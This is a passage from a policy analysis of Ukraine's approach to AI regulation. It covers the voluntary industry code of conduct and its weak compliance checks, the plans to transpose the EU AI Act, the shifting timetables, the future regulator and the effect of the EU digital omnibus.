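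The first signatories were Grammarly, MacPaw, LetsData, DroneUA, WINSTARS.AI, Gametree.me, YouScan.io, EVE.calls, Valtech, LUN, BlueBird, SoftServe, Uklon and Preply. They range from SoftServe, one of Ukraine's largest IT companies, to Gametree.me, whose app helps gamers find people to play with. The code has eight principles, each with a list of measures companies may choose from.

| Principle | Example of a measure |
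|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Assess risks to human rights throughout a system's life |
| Safety and robustness | Record security incidents and fix the gaps |
| Privacy and data protection | Tell people how automated decisions work and whether a human can review them |
| Equity and fairness | Use training data that reflect the diversity of the population |
| Transparency | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI system |
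| Human oversight and monitoring | Set up a channel for complaints |
| Awareness and leadership | Support research and public education |
| Intellectual property | Respond to reports of possible infringement |

The promises are loose because companies apply the principles within the limits of their internal policies, confidentiality agreements and other contracts, and decide for themselves which risk management measures are necessary. The principles on privacy and intellectual property partly repeat existing law, which companies must obey whether or not they sign. The code also excludes national security and defence, so it would not cover any military work by a company such as DroneUA, which supplies unmanned systems.

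During the code's initial phase, a company complies if it carries out at least one example from the principles in the reporting period and describes it in a report. A company could set up an email address for AI complaints, report this, and comply without testing any of its systems for bias. The code gives no end date for the initial phase.

The ministry's publicity claimed much more than the companies had done. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian IT leaders set standards for the use of AI* (2024), citing the ministry, reported on 18 December that the 14 companies "have implemented standards". The companies had signed the code two days earlier, and it gave them six months just to prepare.

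### Who checks the signatories

On 30 June 2025, 14 companies founded a self-regulatory organisation to run the code. The founders are the same as the first signatories, but with Yieldy in place of BlueBird. CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association, a trade body, provide the secretariat, according to the association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025).

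The founding memorandum, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025) put online, requires signatories to report on the previous year by 31 January. The secretariat reviews the reports and can recommend improvements. If it finds a violation, it can issue a warning or demand corrective action and an extra report. A majority at the members' general meeting can vote to remove a company from the public list of signatories if it ignores the secretariat or repeatedly breaks the code. Companies can also sign the code without joining the organisation if they can show real AI work, such as an in-house team or a product in use.

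These procedures are more detailed than those of many voluntary codes, but nobody involved is fully independent. Companies vote on whether to expel their partners and competitors. The IT Ukraine Association represents the industry, and CEDEM helped launch the code and has an interest in its success. UkrINTEI described the arrangement as companies monitoring their own compliance, with help from the secretariat.

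The Ministry of Digital Transformation's template for annual reports is a more serious weakness. For each principle, it has space for the names of internal documents and the dates when the company last reviewed them. Companies include only the principles they worked on that year, and confirmation by an independent third party is optional. The template has no section for problems, which the code requires companies to report, or for violations, which the memorandum requires them to report. The secretariat can ask for more information. Without it, a report could show that a company has a policy against bias but not that its system treats people fairly.

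Under the code, companies must share their reports with other signatories but don't have to publish them, so the public may not see them at all. Companies can inform the public through annual materials such as blog posts. The IT Ukraine Association, however, announced that every company must report publicly at least once a year.

The first reports were due on 31 January 2026. CEDEM mentions the duty to report in its annual report but does not mention receiving any reports. This is weak evidence that none were submitted, since CEDEM was describing its work in 2025. No signatory appears to have published a compliance report by December 2026.

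A later Ukrainian copy of the code from the Ministry of Digital Transformation lists 17 signatories, all of them companies. Artellence, Vodafone Ukraine and Berta are the additions, but the copy does not give the dates they joined. The group is small compared with the 219 companies in the industry study that the ministry used for the White Paper. The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct for the Ethical and Responsible Use of AI* (2025), an entry in its policy database, also connects the code with trust and safety in the public sector, but no state body has signed it.

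### Whether reputation is enough

The ministry expected companies to keep their promises because breaking them would damage their reputation. Companies do seem to have signed for the sake of their reputation. DroneUA wrote that the code would strengthen international trust in Ukrainian developers and make the country more attractive to investors. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ethical implementation of AI*, the founder of EVE.calls, which makes voice AI, called joining the self-regulatory organisation "an investment in trust".

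It is less clear that reputation makes companies comply after they sign. A company risks its reputation only if outsiders can learn that it broke a promise, and the memorandum does not require the secretariat to publish reports or warnings. Expulsion would be visible on the public list, but a company would be expelled only after ignoring warnings or offending repeatedly.

Reputation also works better for products that people choose for themselves. A user who distrusts Grammarly can switch to another writing assistant, but a job applicant or borrower does not choose the system that assesses them, and the employer or bank that chooses it may care more about price and speed.

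Oleksandr Krakovetsky, the head of the software company DevRain, told Ukrainska Pravda that the memorandum has no legal force and is mainly declarative. He accepted that well-known companies fear for their reputation, but said this does not stop people who use AI for fraud or attacks. He proposed letting developers of low-risk systems assess themselves and requiring independent certification for systems that affect people's lives and safety. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach, and it would fill the largest gap in the code. It would also cost more, and Krakovetsky doubted that Ukrainian companies could afford to follow even the existing principles in full.

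Signatories told the same outlet about some useful practices. At SoftServe, security, IT and legal teams check AI tools before anyone uses them. Uklon, a ride-hailing service with 16 AI applications, has internal policies on AI. MacPaw was considering how to let users delete everything its assistant Eney had stored about them. But none of the three companies presented these practices as a result of the code, and Uklon offered to share policies it already had. The code may have attracted companies that were already fairly careful, in which case a list of signatories is weak evidence of its effect.

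### The offer to large AI platforms

Under the ministry's plan, Ukrainian non-governmental organisations would screen complaints about AI and pass on only those involving violations of both human rights and the platform's terms of use. The plan borrows the idea of a "trusted flagger" from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give priority to reports from approved organisations.

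This would be cheap and could help people quickly, but the platforms' own terms would set the standard. If those terms allowed a harmful practice, the organisation would have nothing to enforce.

The ministry hoped to cover 84% of rights violations with four agreements, but that figure is the companies' combined share of the global generative AI market in 2023. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated their individual shares at 39%, 30%, 8% and 7%. Even if each company caused harm in proportion to its market share, and generative AI caused half of all violations, the agreements would cover only 42% of them. Coverage would fall further because some victims would never complain and some harmful uses would not break the platforms' terms.

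Ukrainians also seem to come across other kinds of AI. In a January 2024 Kantar survey cited in the White Paper, 34% of respondents named face recognition among the AI products they knew or used, about as many as named ChatGPT (33%).

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Google accepted the offer. In March 2026, Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described the partnership as a proposal.

### An invented example: a CV-screening firm

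A hypothetical small firm in Kyiv sells employers a program that it has trained on past hiring decisions to rank job applicants. This example assumes that all the ministry's tools are working.

The firm starts with the impact assessment and gets a "high" rating, because a biased program could shut qualified people out of work. The rating and the firm's size help it get into the sandbox. There, experts notice that the program gives low scores to women who have taken parental leave, because managers had often rejected such applicants. The firm retrains the program and tests it again.

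Next, the firm fills in the labelling form. It describes its training data, explains that the program produces a score from 1 to 100, and states that a recruiter checks every rejection. It then signs the code of conduct, and in January it sends the secretariat a report with the name of its anti-bias policy and the date of the last review.

The firm now has an impact rating, advice from the sandbox, a label for its website and a place on the list of signatories. Its product is also fairer, mostly because of the sandbox. But it has no certificate, and no authority in an EU country has to accept the results.

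The EU AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, so before selling the program in the EU, the firm would have to meet the Act's full duties on risk management, documentation and logs, and have a quality management system. It would also have to carry out a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the program in an EU database. As a company outside the EU, it would need an authorised representative there. The sandbox tests and the notes for the label would help with the documentation, but the firm would have to do the rest separately.

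In Ukraine, the firm could have sold the program without taking any of these steps. Data protection law would still apply, supervised by the Ombudsman, according to CMS. The code might not help a rejected applicant. It gives "users" the right to challenge important decisions, and defines a user as someone who interacts with the AI-based service. An applicant whose CV the employer uploads may not fit that definition, and may never learn that a program ranked the CV.

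## Writing the EU AI Act into Ukrainian law

EU officials met Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024 to explain how candidate countries should adopt EU law, including digital law. According to the White Paper by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, they told Ukraine to transpose the AI Act before joining rather than leave AI unregulated until the Act applied directly. Ukraine would also need a supervisory body that was already operating when it joined and had enough experience to apply the Act. The officials would not accept the Council of Europe's AI convention as a substitute. They did not set dates when particular duties had to take effect. This suited the ministry because it could promise an EU-style law and still decide when companies would have to comply.

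### The ministry's drafting rules

The ministry planned to start drafting as soon as the EU had finally adopted the Act, and set itself these rules:

- write nothing that contradicts the Act
- do not mix the Act with provisions from other countries' laws
- adopt the Act in steps where necessary

Adopting the Act in steps leaves gaps. The ministry did not want to fill them with British or American rules, for example, because companies would have to adapt to those and then adapt again when the EU's rules took effect.

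The ministry was less clear about which duties it could postpone. It expected to postpone mainly duties on the vast majority of AI systems. But the Act's heaviest duties fall on the smaller high-risk group, so a company that makes hiring software could not tell from the White Paper whether its own duties would be postponed.

### How the timetable moved

When the ministry presented the Roadmap in October 2023, it expected a draft law in 2024, according to the trade site Unlock Blockchain. It has since changed its timetable several times.

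| Date of plan | What the ministry expected |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Draft law in 2024 |
| June 2024 | 20% of the AI Act in a draft law by 2026, 50% by 2027 |
| October 2025 | Self-regulation by 2027, legal alignment by 2030 |
| March 2026 (draft) | AI bill to the Cabinet by December 2026, bill on a regulator by June 2027 |
| June 2026 (draft) | AI bill to the Cabinet by December 2026, bill on a regulator by June 2028 |

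The percentages come from a diagram in the White Paper, where the ministry called them a possible timeline and did not explain what they measure. The AI Act has 113 articles, so a law with 20% of them would have about 23. But the Act's list of banned uses takes up one article, while its rules on high-risk systems take up dozens, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how well a law would protect people. The 20% could also refer to a share of the Act's duties, or of the systems they cover.

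The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine gave the later dates in *AI regulation* (2025) and attributed them to the White Paper, although the White Paper's timeline does not include 2030. The two timetables could be compatible if half the Act became Ukrainian law by 2027 and the rest by 2030. That would require parliament to pass a bill very soon after the Cabinet received it.

The draft AI strategy of March 2026 gave companies two different timetables for regulation. In one chapter, the Ministry of Digital Transformation planned voluntary tools for 2024–2027 and full alignment with the EU for 2027–2030. In another, the voluntary phase ran from 2026 to 2028, and AI legislation would take effect in 2028–2030.

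Drafting also started late. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, but the group preparing the Ukrainian bill did not meet until June 2026, two years after the ministry had said work would begin.

### Fedorov's promise not to copy the EU

On 18 June 2025 Fedorov told an audience in Ukraine, "We definitely won't adopt European acts word for word." According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025), he argued that Ukraine's AI market was not developed enough to need strict regulation. It had no large AI models of its own and no cloud infrastructure on the scale of Amazon's or Microsoft's. Fedorov accepted that companies needed some legal framework, but wanted to protect competition and avoid overregulation. He said Ukraine was "not rushing" because it still had time to adopt EU acts.

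A year earlier, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine had promised "a law analogous to the European AI Act". Such a law has to name Ukrainian authorities and fit Ukrainian court procedure, but it need not repeat every sentence of the Act. The White Paper had also already allowed the state to introduce duties gradually, so Fedorov's position on these points was not new.

Fedorov's reasons are harder to reconcile with the White Paper. He wrote in its foreword that "identical legal regimes" would help attract investment. The ministry added that it had no moral right to obstruct EU membership by contradicting EU law for the economic benefit of one sector. It also treated Ukraine's small home market as a reason to follow the EU, but by June 2025 Fedorov was citing the state of that market as a reason for lighter rules.

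Fedorov did not say whether he meant that some duties should come later or that Ukraine should leave them out until it joins the EU. The two positions are compatible if he meant a delay, but leaving duties out would depart from what the EU had asked for in April 2024. The ministry's later documents support the first reading. The June 2026 draft of the Cabinet of Ministers' AI strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, still has the goal of bringing Ukrainian law into full compliance with the AI Act. Accession would remove any differences anyway.

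### The working group and the missing bill

Pressure for a law grew in spring 2026. In March the European Commission made harmonising AI legislation with the EU's a formal condition of Ukraine's accession, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). The EU had already asked for transposition in 2024. Ukraine's national programme for adapting its legislation to EU law, adopted in April 2026, provides for a separate law on AI.

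The working group first met in June and discussed the bill's concept and structure, the future regulator and how to prepare the industry. It has more than 100 participants, including members of parliament, officials, Ukrainian and international experts, and representatives of non-governmental organisations. So many people can hardly write a bill together, so a smaller team will presumably draft it.

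SUD.UA reported that the group met at a parliamentary committee, while dev.ua placed the meeting at the ministry and called the group a joint one. The difference could affect the bill's route to parliament. The ministry plans to send the bill to the Cabinet, which would then submit it to parliament, but members of parliament can also register a bill themselves without going through the Cabinet.

The ministry, then led by acting minister Bornyakov, announced that Ukraine was moving from self-regulation to a binding law, according to SUD.UA's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). It cited the regulatory sandbox as evidence that the country was ready. The sandbox had received 90 applications in a year, and 23 experts had audited 15 AI products there. The audits are useful practice for a future regulator, but 15 products is a small number for a country that had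 243 AI companies in 2023.

The ministry does not appear to have published a bill by early December 2026, though its plan gave it until the end of that month to send one to the Cabinet. It is unclear whether any member of parliament has registered a separate AI bill.

Without a text, the contents of the law can only be pieced together from the ministry's plans.

| Subject | What the ministry has announced | What is still open |
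|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Full alignment with the AI Act, so presumably the EU's tiers | How they will fit with a separate national risk classification |
| Regulator | A Unified Digital Regulator to supervise the AI market | Which body it will be and who will pay for it |
| Penalties | No amounts | The size of fines and who can impose them |
| Deferred duties | Some duties will start after the law takes effect | Which duties, and when |

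In its March draft strategy, the ministry also wanted people to have effective ways to challenge automated decisions, particularly in sensitive areas. This would help people whom the voluntary code may not cover, such as rejected job applicants. So far, the draft lists this as an expected result but sets no procedure or deadline for complaints.

### Rules outside the AI law

A planned national classification of AI systems by level of risk could complicate alignment with the EU AI Act. In the June 2026 draft of the operational plan, the Ministry of Digital Transformation scheduled the classification for December 2028, two years after the bill is due. It would take account of martial law and include separate provisions for defence and security systems. The defence ministry is listed first among the responsible bodies.

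This differs from the White Paper, which left out the whole defence sector. A classification could settle how to treat image recognition software that a company sells to both the army and the police. But if it also classified civilian systems differently from the AI Act, it would break the ministry's rule against contradicting EU law.

The same draft includes some binding rules that may be in place before the AI law. By December 2026, the state communications security service was to decide which types of AI system must be able to work offline and how to check that they can. It was also to introduce a compulsory security assessment of training data for state AI projects. The EU AI Act has no general requirement to work offline, but Ukraine clearly needs one because Russian attacks regularly cut the power. Ukraine can justify such additions on security grounds, but each one moves its rules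 further from the regime identical to the EU's that Fedorov described in 2024.

Medicine may get its own rules too. The health minister, Viktor Liashko, discussed a legislative initiative on AI in healthcare with the head of parliament's health committee, according to the Cabinet's website. The White Paper allowed for sector laws, but the AI Act already covers AI in many medical devices, so the drafters of a healthcare law and of Ukraine's version of the Act will have to agree on who checks a diagnostic program and against which requirements.

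### A regulator that comes after the law

The ministry wants a single digital regulator to supervise AI. In March 2026 it planned to send the Cabinet a bill on this regulator by June 2027, according to its *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*. By June 2026 it had moved the date to June 2028, which widened the gap between the AI bill and the regulator bill from six months to eighteen.

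If parliament passed the AI law in 2027 and its duties took effect at once, Ukraine would have a law without a regulator, an outcome the ministry rejected in 2024. Parliament could delay most duties until the regulator was ready, but then the law would change little for people in Ukraine before about 2029. Parliament could also give a temporary role to an existing body such as the Ombudsman, who already supervises data protection. The ministry has not announced such an arrangement.

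The ministry had ruled out creating a new authority during the war. The March 2026 draft strategy offers a cheaper option, which is to build the regulator on existing institutions or change their powers. The national commission that regulates electronic communications is a plausible candidate because it is among the bodies responsible for preparing the bill.

The regulator's funding and independence are still unsettled. The June draft strategy calls for a regulator that meets EU standards of independence and for a budget and experts to launch it, but the part on the regulator gives no sum. The ministry promotes AI, runs AI services on Diia and wants Ukraine to be among the world's top three countries for AI in the public sector by 2030. A regulator under its control may struggle to be independent because it would have to inspect the ministry's own products.

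### The 2030 strategy and its single respondent

The ministry released the first draft of the strategy on 30 March 2026 in *The Path to AI Development by 2030*, and held a formal consultation on a revised version from 15 to 30 June. According to the ministry's consultation report, the only organisation to take part was the telecommunications association TELAS. The ministry accepted two of its proposals, one to clarify that the threat from foreign cloud services concerns state information resources and one to require that the AI regulator not duplicate the powers of other bodies. It rejected a sentence warning that state platforms should not monopolise the market, saying that competition law already covers this.

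The formal consultation drew one response, which is very little for a strategy meant to guide AI policy until 2030. Others may have commented on the March draft or through the working group, and companies may have seen no reason to object to a strategy that puts adoption first. But no digital rights group used the consultation to question the eighteen-month gap before the regulator is in place.

In summer 2026 the Cabinet was preparing to approve the strategy and its operational plan, according to dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*. It is unclear whether the Cabinet has since approved them. The end-of-2026 deadline for the AI bill does not depend on that approval, because a separate government action plan also sets it. The date for the regulator is less firm because it comes from the draft operational plan.

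### European help and the Council of Europe convention

In July 2025 the ministry began a partnership with EU4Digital, a programme that the European Commission supports. The partnership is meant to provide expertise on transposing the AI Act and supervising AI. More than 150 people from parliament, the Ombudsman's office, the communications regulator, the defence ministry, business and universities attended the first workshops on 7 October 2025. The training is more useful than another general conference on AI because many of these bodies would have to apply the law or comply with it. The ministry has not reported what the workshops changed in the draft law.

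On 31 October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine announced that Ukraine had joined the European AI Board, where EU countries coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The announcement overstates Ukraine's role, because under the Act the Board consists of one representative from each member state. A candidate country can at most attend as an observer or guest and cannot vote. Attending could still help Ukrainian officials learn about problems with the Act before they have to enforce it themselves.

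The Council of Europe convention commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use, but leaves them a good deal of choice about how. Ukraine could implement it through a dedicated law or through other measures, including voluntary ones for companies. The AI Act gives companies much more specific duties, which is why EU officials refused to accept the convention as a replacement.

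Ukraine has been involved in this work since 2020, when it joined the Council of Europe committee that studied whether a treaty was needed. It signed the convention in May 2025. Parliament could ratify the convention before it passes a full AI law, because ratification does not require a market regulator on the EU model. The convention would give people some international guarantees in the meantime, although an individual could not use it to make a company correct its software.

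### How the digital omnibus changes the target

The EU has been changing the AI Act while Ukraine prepares to copy it. According to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так*, the EU agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that softens the Act, and postponed the restrictions on high-risk AI until December 2027. These restrictions, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, had been due to start in August 2026.

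If Ukraine brought its law fully into line at the end of 2030, it would be three years behind the EU on these duties, compared with more than four under the old dates. Ukrainian exporters would also have more time to comply. The hypothetical CV-screening firm in Kyiv would have until December 2027 to prepare its documentation and conformity assessment for EU customers.

In January 2026, before the EU had agreed on the package, an economic researcher argued in European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* that the planned delay would let Ukrainian companies prepare without haste. The researcher warned that introducing strict rules too early could hold back a growing industry, but that the industry would lose access to an important market if Ukraine ignored EU standards. The article described alignment as "a matter of timing, not choice". This is right about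 the EU's demands, because Ukraine must still transpose the high-risk duties and set up a regulator, even if those duties start later.

The ministry had chosen its gradual approach by October 2023, two years before the Commission proposed the omnibus. The omnibus is therefore a poor explanation for Ukraine's initial decision to wait, although Kozhukhar and Petrenko list uncertainty about it among the reasons for the approach. It is a better reason to draft carefully now, because a bill based on the 2024 text would already be out of date, and the ministry's rule against contradicting the Act has to refer to the Act as amended.

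Under the new dates, EU authorities should have six months of experience with the high-risk duties by June 2028, when Ukraine's bill on the regulator is due. Ukraine could use that experience to judge how many inspectors it needs and which powers they will use most.

Technical standards are another source of delay. Under the AI Act, companies can show they meet many of its requirements by following harmonised European standards. In March 2026 the ministry planned to have at least ten matching Ukrainian standards on quality management and risk assessment by December 2027. In June it moved the deadline to December 2028, a year after the EU's obligations for high-risk systems begin. Ukrainian companies that sell these systems in the EU will therefore have to prepare using the European standards.
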